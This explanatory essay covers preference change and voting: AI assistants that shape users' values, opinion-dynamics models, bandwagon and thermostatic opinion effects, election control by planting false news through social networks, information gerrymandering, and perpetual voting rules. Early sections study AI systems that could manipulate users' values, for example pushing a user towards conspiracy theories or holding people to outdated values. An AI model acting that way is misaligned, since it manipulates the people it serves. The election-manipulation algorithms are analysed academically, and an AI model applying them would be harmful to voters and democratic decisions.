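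Suppose a town wants to turn a derelict plot into a park. Under ParetoUD, a single resident can block the park because of an opinion that they don't yet hold and may never hold. If each evaluation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of favouring the derelict plot, then with 1,000 residents and one evaluation each, the park has about a 37 per cent chance of passing. If each resident could reach two evaluations, the chance falls to about 14 per cent, and with 10,000 such residents it is about 2 in a billion. The Pareto axiom for voting rules is much weaker, since it rules out an alternative only if everyone prefers the same other one.

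The town could require agreement from most evaluations instead of all, but it would then have to decide how to count them. If each possible evaluation counted as one vote, a resident who might come to hold any of five views would have five votes, while a neighbour whose view would never change would have one.

Other researchers approach groups differently. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that judges how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, each person's assistant learns a moving average of that person's past values and draws them back towards it. If λ is the weight on the latest values, V, the assistant's model M follows the rule

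M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

With λ = 0.1, if someone's position on an issue jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the assistant's model of it reaches only 0.41 after five rounds. Earlier preferences therefore still count, even if no designer decided they should. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such assistants can keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances.

### Which changes are legitimate

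Derek the poet comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses whether a past ambition to be a poet gives someone a reason to write poems after the ambition has gone. Carroll and colleagues also discuss what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, according to which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. They find it similar to initial reward, perhaps with a new plan in each round. An assistant that kept replanning would encourage Derek until he became an unhappy poet, then stop, and start again if his ambition returned.

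Pettigrew's weighted average gives some weight to every self's evaluation. If the original Bob's evaluation has weight w and the converted Bob's has 1 − w, showing conspiracy theories scores 100 − 200w a round and doing nothing scores 110w − 100. Preventing Bob's conversion therefore requires w to be at least 20/31, or about 65 per cent. The same weight on tired Diana's evaluation would stop her trainer, so a designer who wants to protect Bob and help Diana must choose different weights for them. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans.

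A designer could instead give priority to informed preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. This might distinguish the two cases, since a better-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories, while energised Diana needn't be mistaken about anything. It helps less with Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Nobody can put people into this ideal state and ask them what they want, so a designer would have to infer it from imperfect feedback. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) sets a more modest standard, which requires AI to remain accurate, competent, honest and lawful, and to adapt to people's differing values within those limits.

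Other proposals look at how a change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, applies part of this distinction. Under its criteria, a model does not distort a user's values by helping them articulate values they already held, or by correcting a factual mistake that had led to a moral view. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes stricter requirements for systems with more power over preferences. It says people should be able to contest and reverse such a system's influence, and its designers should measure well-being independently of how much people use the system.

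*Constructive Alignment* treats alignment as the regulation of AI's influence on preferences, which its authors consider unavoidable and often good. A system would maximise its estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end.
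- The system should change preferences only by a limited amount, both in total and in each step.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob may endorse his conversion. The limit on influence could prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing the person's average preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. Suppose preferences on some issue run from −1 to 1 and would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushed people to either extreme with equal probability would leave the average at 0, so it would count as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares all the probabilities.

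Kanwal and Tran also let the baseline vary with the setting, such as minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. For Bob, the baseline could be an assistant that does nothing, and for Diana, a human trainer who would nudge her anyway. The limit could then block Bob's conversion and permit Diana's exercise, even though their rewards and transitions are identical. The designer would still have to judge which kind of influence is acceptable when choosing the baseline.

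## Opinion change in networks before a vote

In models of opinion dynamics, people change their opinions in response to one another instead of to the group's decisions. With a vote added at the end, these models show how discussion can change the result.

In a simple example, three voters' support for a proposal is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each votes yes if their support is above 0.5, so the proposal loses by two votes to one. If voters 2 and 3 first talk to voter 1, and each moves to the average of voter 1's view and their own, their support rises to (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and the proposal passes by three votes to none. The result changes because averaging, unlike a majority vote, takes into account how strongly people feel, and voter 1 is much further above the threshold than the others are below it.

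### Averaging and attachment to first opinions

The social psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed the standard averaging model. Person i gives each person j a fixed weight wᵢⱼ, with weights that add up to 1, and everyone updates at the same time:

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives the conditions for agreement. If everyone puts some weight on their own current opinion, opinions always settle. They settle on a consensus from every starting point exactly when at least one person's opinion can reach everybody else, directly or through others. Two groups that each ignore outsiders can therefore disagree forever. If people put no weight on their own opinions, opinions may never settle, as when two people who disagree keep adopting each other's view.

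When a consensus forms, it is a weighted average of the initial opinions, and French called a person's weight in it their social power. Suppose three people stand in a line, and each averages equally over themselves and their immediate neighbours. The middle person has a social power of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each. If one person starts with support of 0.7 for a proposal and the others with 0.4, the consensus is about 0.53 when the supporter is in the middle and 0.49 when the supporter is at one end. The same three initial opinions therefore lead the proposal to pass unanimously in the first case and fail unanimously in the second.

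Real groups often stay divided, and in the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a model that does so too. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was to let people remain attached to their initial opinions. Each person has a susceptibility λᵢ between 0 and 1:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

If λᵢ = 1 for everyone, this is DeGroot's model. Opinions settle whenever each person is attached to their initial opinion to some degree or is influenced, perhaps indirectly, by someone who is. They usually settle at different values. If voters 2 and 3 in the first example have a susceptibility of ½, their support ends at about 0.57 while voter 1 stays at 0.9. The proposal still passes unanimously despite this permanent disagreement, but it fails if voters 2 and 3 have a susceptibility of ⅓ or less.

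This model also has better evidence than most. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 judgment by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that it was the only model researchers had tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

### Listening only to similar opinions

In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model, each person moves to the unweighted average of all opinions within distance ε of theirs, including their own. If everyone has the same ε, opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds, and *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) notes that any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than ε.

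With ε = 0.3, the voters at 0.9 and 0.4 don't influence each other and the proposal still loses. Suppose a fourth voter joins at 0.65, within 0.3 of everyone else. After one round the opinions are 0.775, 0.59, 0.48 and 0.48. These are all close enough to influence one another, so in the next round everyone moves to 0.58. The discussion turns what would have been a 2–2 tie into a 4–0 vote in favour.

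A larger ε can reduce agreement. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in ε turns a consensus into five clusters.

If people have different bounds, their opinions need not settle. Many researchers had conjectured that they would, but *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) gives a counterexample with six people. One stays at 0 and another at 1, and in effect neither listens to anybody. The other four, two with a bound of 0.25 and two with a bound of 0.59, drift back and forth between them, and all six opinions return to their starting values every ten rounds. Nobody crosses 0.5, so a vote with the usual threshold would always be a 3–3 tie. If people voted yes above 0.3, the proposal would pass 4–2 in five of every ten rounds and tie in the other five. The cycle depends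 on the details of the rule for updating opinions. In a related model where people meet in random pairs, opinions settle with probability one even with unequal bounds, according to *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024).

### Following the majority

In other models, people hold one of only two opinions. In threshold models, a person switches when a large enough share of their neighbours holds the other view. In majority dynamics, that threshold is one half. *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs* (2025) describes it as an election season in which voters poll their friends every evening and support the majority side the next morning, or keep their current side if there is a tie. If friendship is mutual, the process always ends up either staying in one state or alternating between two.

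The result of the vote can alternate too. Suppose two people support a proposal and three oppose it. Each supporter is friends with all three opponents, and there are no other friendships. The proposal would lose 2–3 today. Overnight, everyone sees that all their friends disagree with them and switches, so it would win 3–2 tomorrow and lose again the day after. If people reconsider one at a time instead, the order determines the result. The proposal fails 0–5 if the two supporters go first, because they join the opposition, and passes 5–0 if the three opponents go first.

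Such reversals need a special network. In a large random network, a modest initial lead usually grows until everyone agrees. *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (2026) cites a result by Tran and Vu for networks in which any two people are friends with probability ½. In these networks, an initial lead of at least 40 people is enough if it also increases, however slowly, with the size of the network.

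A rule for breaking ties can also defeat a large majority. In a model by the physicist Serge Galam, which Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) describe in *Opinion Dynamics*, people repeatedly meet in random groups. Each group adopts its majority view on a reform, and a tied group opposes the reform. If groups have four members and a share P of a large population supports the reform, the share after one round is the chance that a group contains at least three supporters:

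P⁴ + 4P³(1 − P)

Support of 70 per cent falls to 65, then 57, then 42 per cent, so the reform loses its majority after three rounds of discussion. It would need initial support of about 77 per cent to keep its majority.

### From opinions to rankings

With three or more alternatives, people influence one another's rankings. *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks* (Brill, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) studies a process in which a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives in their ranking if a strict majority of the people they listen to rank those two the other way round. A voter may listen to someone who does not listen to them.

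Voters may get stuck in this process. Suppose a voter with the ranking bac listens to three people with the rankings abc, bca and cab. Their majorities form a cycle, preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. If the voter considers a and b first, the ranking becomes abc. The majority prefers c to a, but those two are no longer adjacent, so the voter never swaps them. If the voter considers a and c first, the ranking becomes bca and stays there.

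Whether the process ends depends on the network. If influence never runs in a loop, the process always ends. If everyone listens to everyone else, it always ends when voters update one at a time, but two voters with opposite rankings who update together can keep swapping rankings. For general networks, Brill and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time updating in random order eventually stops if there are only two alternatives, or if the majority view among each voter's influences always forms a proper ranking. They leave other cases open.

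What happens to a Condorcet winner also depends on who listens to whom. When everyone listens to everyone else, each swap moves a voter to the side of the overall majority, so majorities can only grow. With an odd number of voters, the group reaches a consensus exactly when majority preferences contain no cycle, and a Condorcet winner then becomes everyone's first choice.

On a ring, where each voter listens to one other person, a Condorcet winner can disappear. Any ranking that somebody holds can spread round the ring until everyone holds it, even if only one voter in a thousand held it at first. With up to three alternatives, the final consensus can be any ranking that doesn't contradict a unanimous preference, including one that nobody held at first. For example, suppose two voters listen to each other and rank the alternatives b, a, c and a, c, b. If the first adopts the second's order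 of a and b, and the second then adopts the first's order of b and c, both end with a, b, c.

Brill and colleagues show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, which is easy to work out with two alternatives. Suppose 60 of 100 voters on a ring prefer x and the rest prefer y, and in each step a random voter copies the person they listen to. Around the ring, the number of x supporters who listen to a y supporter equals the number of y supporters who listen to an x supporter. Each step is therefore equally likely to add or remove a supporter of x, and x ends up with everyone's support with probability 0.6. A majority vote before the discussion would certainly elect x, whereas a vote held once everyone agrees elects x with the same probability as drawing one of the original ballots at random.

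*Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) models influence through Borda scores. In each round, people average their neighbours' scores and take at most one small step towards the resulting ranking. A group that agrees stays in agreement. But four people in a ring of influence can keep passing four different rankings around forever, and two voters can oscillate forever if each listens mostly to the other and slightly to one of two stubborn opponents. Both cycles persist even if people jump straight to the new ranking, so the small steps don't cause them.

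The winner can depend on whether a network combines preferences by strength or only by comparisons. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) shows this for AI models that each train on their own preference data while staying close to an average of the models they observe. In Vojnović's example, a central model values response A six units above response B, while two others value B one unit above A. He defines a model's influence in the same way as French's social power, and it is ¼ for the central model and ⅜ for each of the others.

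If the models judge responses against a fixed outside standard, they come to agree on the response with the highest influence-weighted reward. This is A, which scores ¼ × 6 = 1.5 against ¾ × 1 = 0.75 for B. If they instead judge each response by how often it beats their neighbours' current responses, a preference can count for at most ½, the amount by which a certain win exceeds even odds. The central model then contributes at most ¼ × ½ = 0.125 to A. The other two prefer B with a probability of 0.73, which is 0.23 above even odds, so they contribute ¾ × 0.23 = 0.17 and B wins. The developers, not the models, determine which rule applies when they choose the standard of comparison.

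### Deliberation and single-peaked preferences

Discussion might help majority rule without producing agreement, by making voters' preferences single-peaked. A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes alternatives less the further they are from it. For a local airport, the line might run from closing it, through keeping the present service, to expanding it. Someone who most wants expansion would rank closure last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't form a cycle in such a profile. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle is a Condorcet winner.

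List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation moves preferences in this direction in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the Australian republic and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut. Organisers interviewed a random sample of people, sent them balanced briefing materials and brought them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and sessions with experts. At the end, participants answered the same questions again. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line along which the most participants had single-peaked rankings and calculated the share who did.

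This share rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on the three with moderate attention, but fell by 0.006 on the three most prominent ones. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven. The organisers there had randomly assigned half the participants to discuss revenue sharing first and half to discuss the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came in the period when they discussed it. This is good evidence that the discussion caused the increase.

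Participants' agreement on first choices, as measured by an index, fell on nine of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, 69 per cent of first choices before the weekend were for new wind or solar power. Afterwards, 51 per cent were for energy conservation and 29 per cent for wind or solar. First choices in that poll had become more divided, but the single-peaked share had risen from 0.405 to 0.556.

List and colleagues considered whether people had merely copied political leaders whose preferences were already single-peaked. This is possible in theory, since Brill and colleagues prove that in a network without loops or ties, everyone ends up with single-peaked preferences if the people at the top have them. In the polls, however, the single-peaked share rose by 0.147 among participants who afterwards scored well on factual questions and by 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that learning played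 a part, although attentive people may also be better at copying.

The polls provide less evidence about cycles themselves. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the deliberation, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. No profile became fully single-peaked either, so Black's guarantee never applied and cycles only became less likely. Deliberation had a more visible effect on the Condorcet winner, which changed on eight issues.

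### Which profile to count

If discussion changes the winner that often, a group has to decide whether its voting rule should use people's preferences from before or after they influenced one another. Sometimes both exist at the same time. In one reading of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, which *Countering Election Sway* adopts, the initial opinion is a private conviction that never changes, and peer pressure affects only what people express. With a susceptibility of ½, voters 2 and 3 would then raise their hands for the proposal but vote against it in a secret ballot, so it would pass 3–0 by show of hands and fail 1–2 by secret ballot.

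One argument for using the earlier profile treats discussion and vote as a single procedure that turns initial preferences into a winner. This procedure may not be anonymous, even if the vote itself uses majority rule, which is. In the line of three people, moving the supporter from one end to the middle reversed the result, although the number of supporters did not change. On the ring, the procedure also fails Condorcet consistency. However, a preference that everyone shares at the start survives under both DeGroot's averaging and Brill and colleagues' swaps. If the discussion ends in consensus, every voting rule that respects unanimity picks the same winner, so the network has in effect determined the outcome before the vote.

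The case for using the later profile is strongest when people have learned something other than their neighbours' opinions. Participants in the Deliberative Polls heard arguments and scored about 22 percentage points higher on factual questions afterwards, so it would be odd to use their first answers instead. Averaging also makes sense for estimates of facts. DeGroot proposed it as a way for experts to pool their probabilities, but it can still count some evidence too often. In the opening example, voter 1's initial view supplies two-thirds of the total weight in the three final opinions. With preferences there is no fact to estimate, and if a voter moves from 0.4 to 0.65 only because a neighbour feels strongly, that neighbour gains part of a second vote.

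A group could try to avoid choosing when to vote by letting the discussion run until opinions settle. This works in some models, and Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intransigence or compromise* that opinions converge even in a series of discussions where each vote affects how stubborn people are in the next discussion. But in Etesami and Touri's example opinions never settle, and in other models the final opinions depend on the order in which people update them. *Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs* (2020) gives a case with 146 voters in which one order ends with 115 ranking c first and another with 115 ranking a first.

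When opinions keep changing, a vote could count their average over time instead of a single profile. Vojnović proves that when models judge responses against their neighbours' current ones, their average behaviour over many rounds comes close to a maximal lottery, a random choice that no alternative beats more than half the time. A committee could similarly poll its members every day for a month and add up the results. For the five friends who switch sides every night, this would give a tie over any even number of days.

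## When the result of a vote changes later opinion

If some voters on the losing side adopt the winning view after each vote, a small difference in initial support can determine which option almost everyone eventually supports. Suppose a large group takes a majority vote between x and y every year, and a tenth of the losing side switches to the winning side after each vote. If x starts with 52 per cent support, its support rises to 52 + 0.1 × 48 = 56.8 per cent, then to 61.1, and eventually approaches 100. If x starts with 48 per cent, y wins, and support for x falls to 43.2 per cent, then to 38.9, and eventually approaches zero.

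Now suppose that after each vote, a tenth of the winning side's supporters turn against their choice. Support for x falls from 52 to 46.8 per cent, so y wins the second vote. A tenth of y's supporters then defect, which brings x back to 52.1 per cent. The majority changes every year, and the winner's share settles at about 52.6 per cent. A larger initial lead only delays the first change. If x starts with 70 per cent, it wins four votes and loses the fifth.

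Both things can happen at once. If a share a of the losers join the winner and a share d of the winners leave, the winner's support s changes to

(1 − d)s + a(1 − s)

When a is larger than d and a + d is at most 1, the first winner keeps winning and its support settles at a/(a + d). With a = 0.1 and d = 0.05, that is two-thirds. When d is larger, the winner keeps changing. The long-run outcome therefore depends on which rate is higher, even if both are small.

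### Evidence that winners gain support

French elections are a good test because many have two rounds, and voters know the first result before they vote again. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Pons, Granzier and Tricaud, 2023) compared candidates who narrowly came first in the first round with those who narrowly came second. These candidates had almost equal support, so later differences between them probably come from the ranking itself. An earlier version of the study, *Rankings Matter Even When They Shouldn't*, estimated that narrowly coming first instead of second raised a candidate's chance of winning the election by 5.8 percentage points, and that narrowly coming second instead of third raised it by 9.9 points.

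In the first model above, a candidate who barely came first would always win the next vote and one who barely came second would always lose it, a gap of 100 points. The French gap is far smaller, and part of it arises because allied parties agree on which candidate should drop out and voters coordinate on the stronger candidate. But Pons and colleagues found that the effect remains strong when only two candidates qualify and nobody needs to coordinate. They attribute this to a bandwagon effect, a desire to vote for the winner. They found similar results in 19 other countries.

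Experiments with opinion polls give mixed results. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, Farjam (2021) had participants vote on how to divide $1,200 between political organisations. Showing them polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7 per cent on average. However, *Off the fence onto the bandwagon*, an experiment with 23,421 Dutch participants, found that plain poll results had no effect on how people intended to vote. Support increased only when the information emphasised that a party was growing in the polls. People can also want to vote for the winner without thinking better of it. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* gives more direct evidence that opinions change. Telling people how popular three public policies were changed their own attitudes to them, by amounts that depended on the issue.

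A decision can also win support through its consequences, for example by creating a benefit that people come to rely on. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the influence of policies on later opinion and behaviour. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 578 estimates of this influence, most of which were not statistically significant. The 94 estimates that Larsen could put on a common scale averaged 0.13, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in the policy was associated with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome. Effects were larger on political participation than on attitudes. When social policies did affect attitudes to social policy, they increased support more often than they reduced it. But most of the studies compared people at a single time, so they can't show how a decision and opinion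 affect each other over several rounds.

### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, describes a response in the opposite direction. Suppose the public has a preferred level of spending, P*, and actual spending is P. Its desire for more spending, R, is the difference:

R = P* − P

When the government spends more, the difference between what it spends and what people want it to spend shrinks, so people ask for less of an increase, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once a room is warm.

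Wlezien tested this with annual surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, a 1 per cent real increase in the defence budget lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. A 10 per cent increase would lower it by 27 points, equivalent to 13.5 per cent of respondents switching from "too little" to "too much". This effect is large, but the estimate is based on only 15 annual observations. For social programmes, a 1 per cent increase lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people generally responded to total social spending rather than spending on each programme.

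People may also react to who won an election. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, studied American opinion on four kinds of social spending from 1976 to 2019. With spending held constant, net support for more spending was about 3 points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. This resembles the model in which winners defect, but a 3-point difference requires only 1.5 per cent of respondents to switch sides, which is far fewer than a tenth of the winners. Some of the difference may be a reaction to things presidents did that the spending figures don't capture.

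The thermostat model doesn't fit every issue. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, apply it to issues that divide the parties, but use other models for nonpartisan issues and long-term cultural change. *Public responsiveness and the macro origins of immigration opinions across western Europe* found a thermostatic response on immigration in 13 democracies. Researchers disagree about whether public support for democracy works this way. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* contrasts the classic theory that democracy creates its own demand with Christopher Claassen's 2020 argument that gains in democracy provoke a backlash. Both reinforcement and backlash could occur, since, as Larsen points out, researchers usually study reinforcement over long periods and backlash over short ones.

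A thermostatic response doesn't require anyone's underlying preferences to change. Suppose a town spends 100 on its parks. Half the residents would ideally spend more than 105, and half would spend less than that. Most residents may say that 100 is too little, but if the council then spends 110, most may say that this is too much. If the council can change spending only in steps of 10, it may alternate between 100 and 110 forever, whereas steps of 5 would let it stop at 105. So the majority can alternate because the ballot has too few options, even when voters' preferences are stable. Underlying preferences can also change. In Van Hauwaert and colleagues' data, the preferred level of social spending rose as the economy grew.

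### Choosing whom to persuade

Someone who wants a particular result can also try to directly change voters' opinions before the vote. *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) models an attacker who can plant a message, such as a false news story, with a limited number of people. Each person influenced by the message moves the attacker's candidate up one place in their ranking and gets one chance to influence each of their contacts, with a given probability of success. Once the message stops spreading, everyone votes for their first choice, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

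Suppose the attacker needs to convert six voters and can plant the message with two people. Ann, Ben and Cara already support the candidate and would pass the message on. Ann would convert voters 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben would convert 1, 2 and 5, and Cara would convert 3, 4 and 6. A greedy attacker first picks the person who converts the most voters, then the person who adds the most new converts. The attacker therefore chooses Ann and then either Ben or Cara, which converts five voters. Choosing Ben and Cara would have converted all six.

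Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that, with two candidates, the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible expected gain in the candidate's margin. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Adding Ben to the list never gains more after other people have been added, because they may already reach some of his contacts. Guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large networks, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

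Maximising the probability of winning is even harder. In the example, the greedy attacker gets five-sixths of the possible converts but has no chance of winning. Everyone's response is certain, so the attacker's probability of winning with any given pair of people is either 0 or 1. A method that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best possible probability would therefore have to find a winning pair whenever one existed. Wilder and Vorobeychik use this argument to prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best possible probability is NP-hard. Their method has a useful guarantee only if the attacker could win easily. For example, if some choice of people would certainly convert four times as many voters as necessary, the method wins with a probability of at least 51 per cent.

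With more than two candidates, the greedy method's worst-case guarantee for the margin falls to about 21 per cent when the attacker wants a candidate to win and 32 per cent when the attacker wants one to lose. The method did better when Wilder and Vorobeychik tested it on four real networks of 1,224 to 2,888 members with randomly assigned preferences. It achieved nearly 100 per cent of the best possible gain in margin with two candidates, and at least 73 per cent with five or ten. Computational difficulty is therefore weak protection against such attacks. The attacker's lack of information may be stronger protection, since these results assume an attacker who knows everyone's ranking and contacts and how likely each contact is to pass on the message.

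*Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules* (2019) extends the problem to elections that use scoring rules, and *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo, 2020) extends it to elections with several winners. In 2017, Robert Bredereck and Edith Elkind studied how someone could manipulate majority dynamics by bribing people, changing who listens to whom, or choosing the order in which people update their opinions.

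In *Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs*, Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues study a briber who pays to move a candidate up in some voters' rankings before opinions spread. When voters update one at a time, an optimistic briber wants the candidate to win under at least one order of updating, and a pessimistic briber wants a win under every order that settles. In the earlier example, where the only friendships were between the two supporters of a proposal and its three opponents, an optimistic briber doesn't need to bribe anyone, because the proposal passes unanimously if the opponents update first. A pessimistic briber has to convert two opponents, because with only one converted, the two supporters would still see a majority against the proposal and could switch before anyone else did.

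### Information gerrymandering

A party can also gain an advantage from the way information flows between voters. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,520 people. Each game had 24 players, divided into two parties of 12. For 240 seconds, players could keep changing how they intended to vote while watching a poll of some of the other players. If one party ended up with more than 60 per cent of the vote, its members each earned 2 and the other party's members each earned 0.5. Otherwise nobody earned anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win, but preferred losing to deadlock.

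In the baseline games, each poll covered three members of each party. The experimenters then changed who saw whom, while keeping the number of polls in which each player appeared equal. This is enough to give one party an advantage. If each of the 24 polls covers six players, there are 144 places, 72 for each party. The yellow party could have four of the six places in 18 polls. The purple party would then have two places in each of those polls and all six in the other six polls. Yellow would lead in three-quarters of the polls with the same total influence as purple. This resembles gerrymandering, where a party wins many districts narrowly while its opponents waste votes on a few large victories.

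Stewart and colleagues also ran games with bots that always voted for their own party. The results were:

| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which a party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | No party favoured | 55% |
| Polls favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | No party favoured | 15% |
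| Bots placed equally for both parties | No party favoured | 0% |

The party favoured by the polls won significantly more often than its opponent. The bots also increased their party's vote, but the difference in how often it won was not statistically significant. If both parties cluster, neither gains and both earn less. Players earned an average of about 0.69 (0.55 × 1.25) with balanced polls, compared with 0.19 when both parties mostly saw their own side.

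Stewart and colleagues found similar imbalances in online political discussion and in records of which legislators sponsored bills together. Their model predicts that imbalances of this size can shift a vote by more than 10 percentage points, assuming that people outside the experiment respond to those around them as the players did. The payments also fixed the players' preferences, so the networks changed only how they voted.

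### Persuasion and strategyproofness

Strategyproofness rules out only gains from casting a false ballot while everyone else's ballots stay the same, so it doesn't prevent any of these tactics. For example, majority rule between two alternatives is strategyproof. If voter 1 wants x and voters 2 and 3 want y, voter 1 can't gain by lying, but can gain by persuading voter 2 to prefer x. Then x wins, and all three ballots are honest.

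A stronger axiom could require that no voter gain from a change in someone else's preferences, but only a rule that always picks the same winner would satisfy it. Suppose a change in Ben's ranking would change the winner from x to y. If Ann prefers y, she gains from the change, and if she prefers x, she gains from the reverse change. Even a dictatorship, which is strategyproof, violates this axiom, because others can gain by persuading the dictator.

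The axiom would also treat a good argument and a false news story alike, since it depends only on whether preferences changed and who gained. A group that wants to allow the argument and stop the false story needs rules about persuasion itself. Wilder and Vorobeychik make such a distinction, describing political advertising and news as often critical to democracy if they are sufficiently transparent.

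### Comparison with the social choice MDP

The two models that start from 52 per cent fit into Parkes and Procaccia's framework. They have two alternatives and one type of voter, and each loser or winner switches independently with probability 0.1. In a group of 100, if winners defect independently at this rate, x has about a 97 per cent chance of losing its majority after the first vote. If the 52 supporters influence one another so that they all defect or all stay, the chance is only 10 per cent.

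An MDP whose states are preference profiles can still model influence through a network, but the planner may then be unable to group voters by type. In a game like Stewart and colleagues', if only party membership mattered, a planner could describe the voting intentions of 24 players by counting the yellow votes in each party, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 states. If each player's position in the network matters, there are 2²⁴ states, or about 16.8 million.

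The thermostat model causes a different problem, because a voter's next ranking also depends on the current level of spending. Suppose a resident's ideal spending on parks is 115. She wants more at 100 and still wants more after spending rises to 110, but she wants less after it rises to 120. Her ranking and the winning alternative were the same before each increase, but her rankings after the two increases differed. The state would therefore have to include the level of spending as well as the voters' rankings.

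The planner in Parkes and Procaccia's model can influence opinion only by choosing the winner, whereas Wilder and Vorobeychik's attacker influences it without choosing the winner. An MDP could include both kinds of action. For each preference profile, its policy would specify a winner and the people to persuade. The usual voting axioms would restrict only the choice of winner.

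## Rules that remember who lost earlier votes

Five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. If they take a majority vote each week, they will always eat French food, and the other two will never get what they want. Lackner (2020) uses this example in *Perpetual Voting* to argue for rules that take earlier decisions into account. A deterministic stationary rule can't divide the dinners between the two cuisines, because the friends submit the same ballots every week and such a rule always gives the same result for the same ballots.

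If the friends divide the dinners by lottery, drawing one ballot at random each week, two in five dinners will be Indian on average. These odds also maximise the product of the friends' expected utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. If French food has probability x, and each friend's preferred dinner is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the product is x³(1 − x)², which is largest at x = 0.6. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar example with one state and two actions. But over ten dinners, there is about a one in six chance that at most two will be Indian. In Lackner's simulations of 20 voters making 20 decisions, a similar random rule gave voters their proportional share less often than most of the rules that took earlier decisions into account.

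### Giving losers more weight

In Lackner's model, voters approve one or more alternatives in each round, and a rule may use the whole record of earlier ballots and winners. One such rule is Perpetual PAV, which he adapted from a method for electing committees. A voter who has approved s of the earlier winners has a weight of 1/(s + 1), and the alternative whose supporters have the greatest total weight wins. The first five dinners go as follows, with ties going to French food:

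| Dinner | Weight for French | Weight for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | French |
| 2 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × ½ = 1 | French |
| 4 | 3 × ⅓ = 1 | 2 × ½ = 1 | French |
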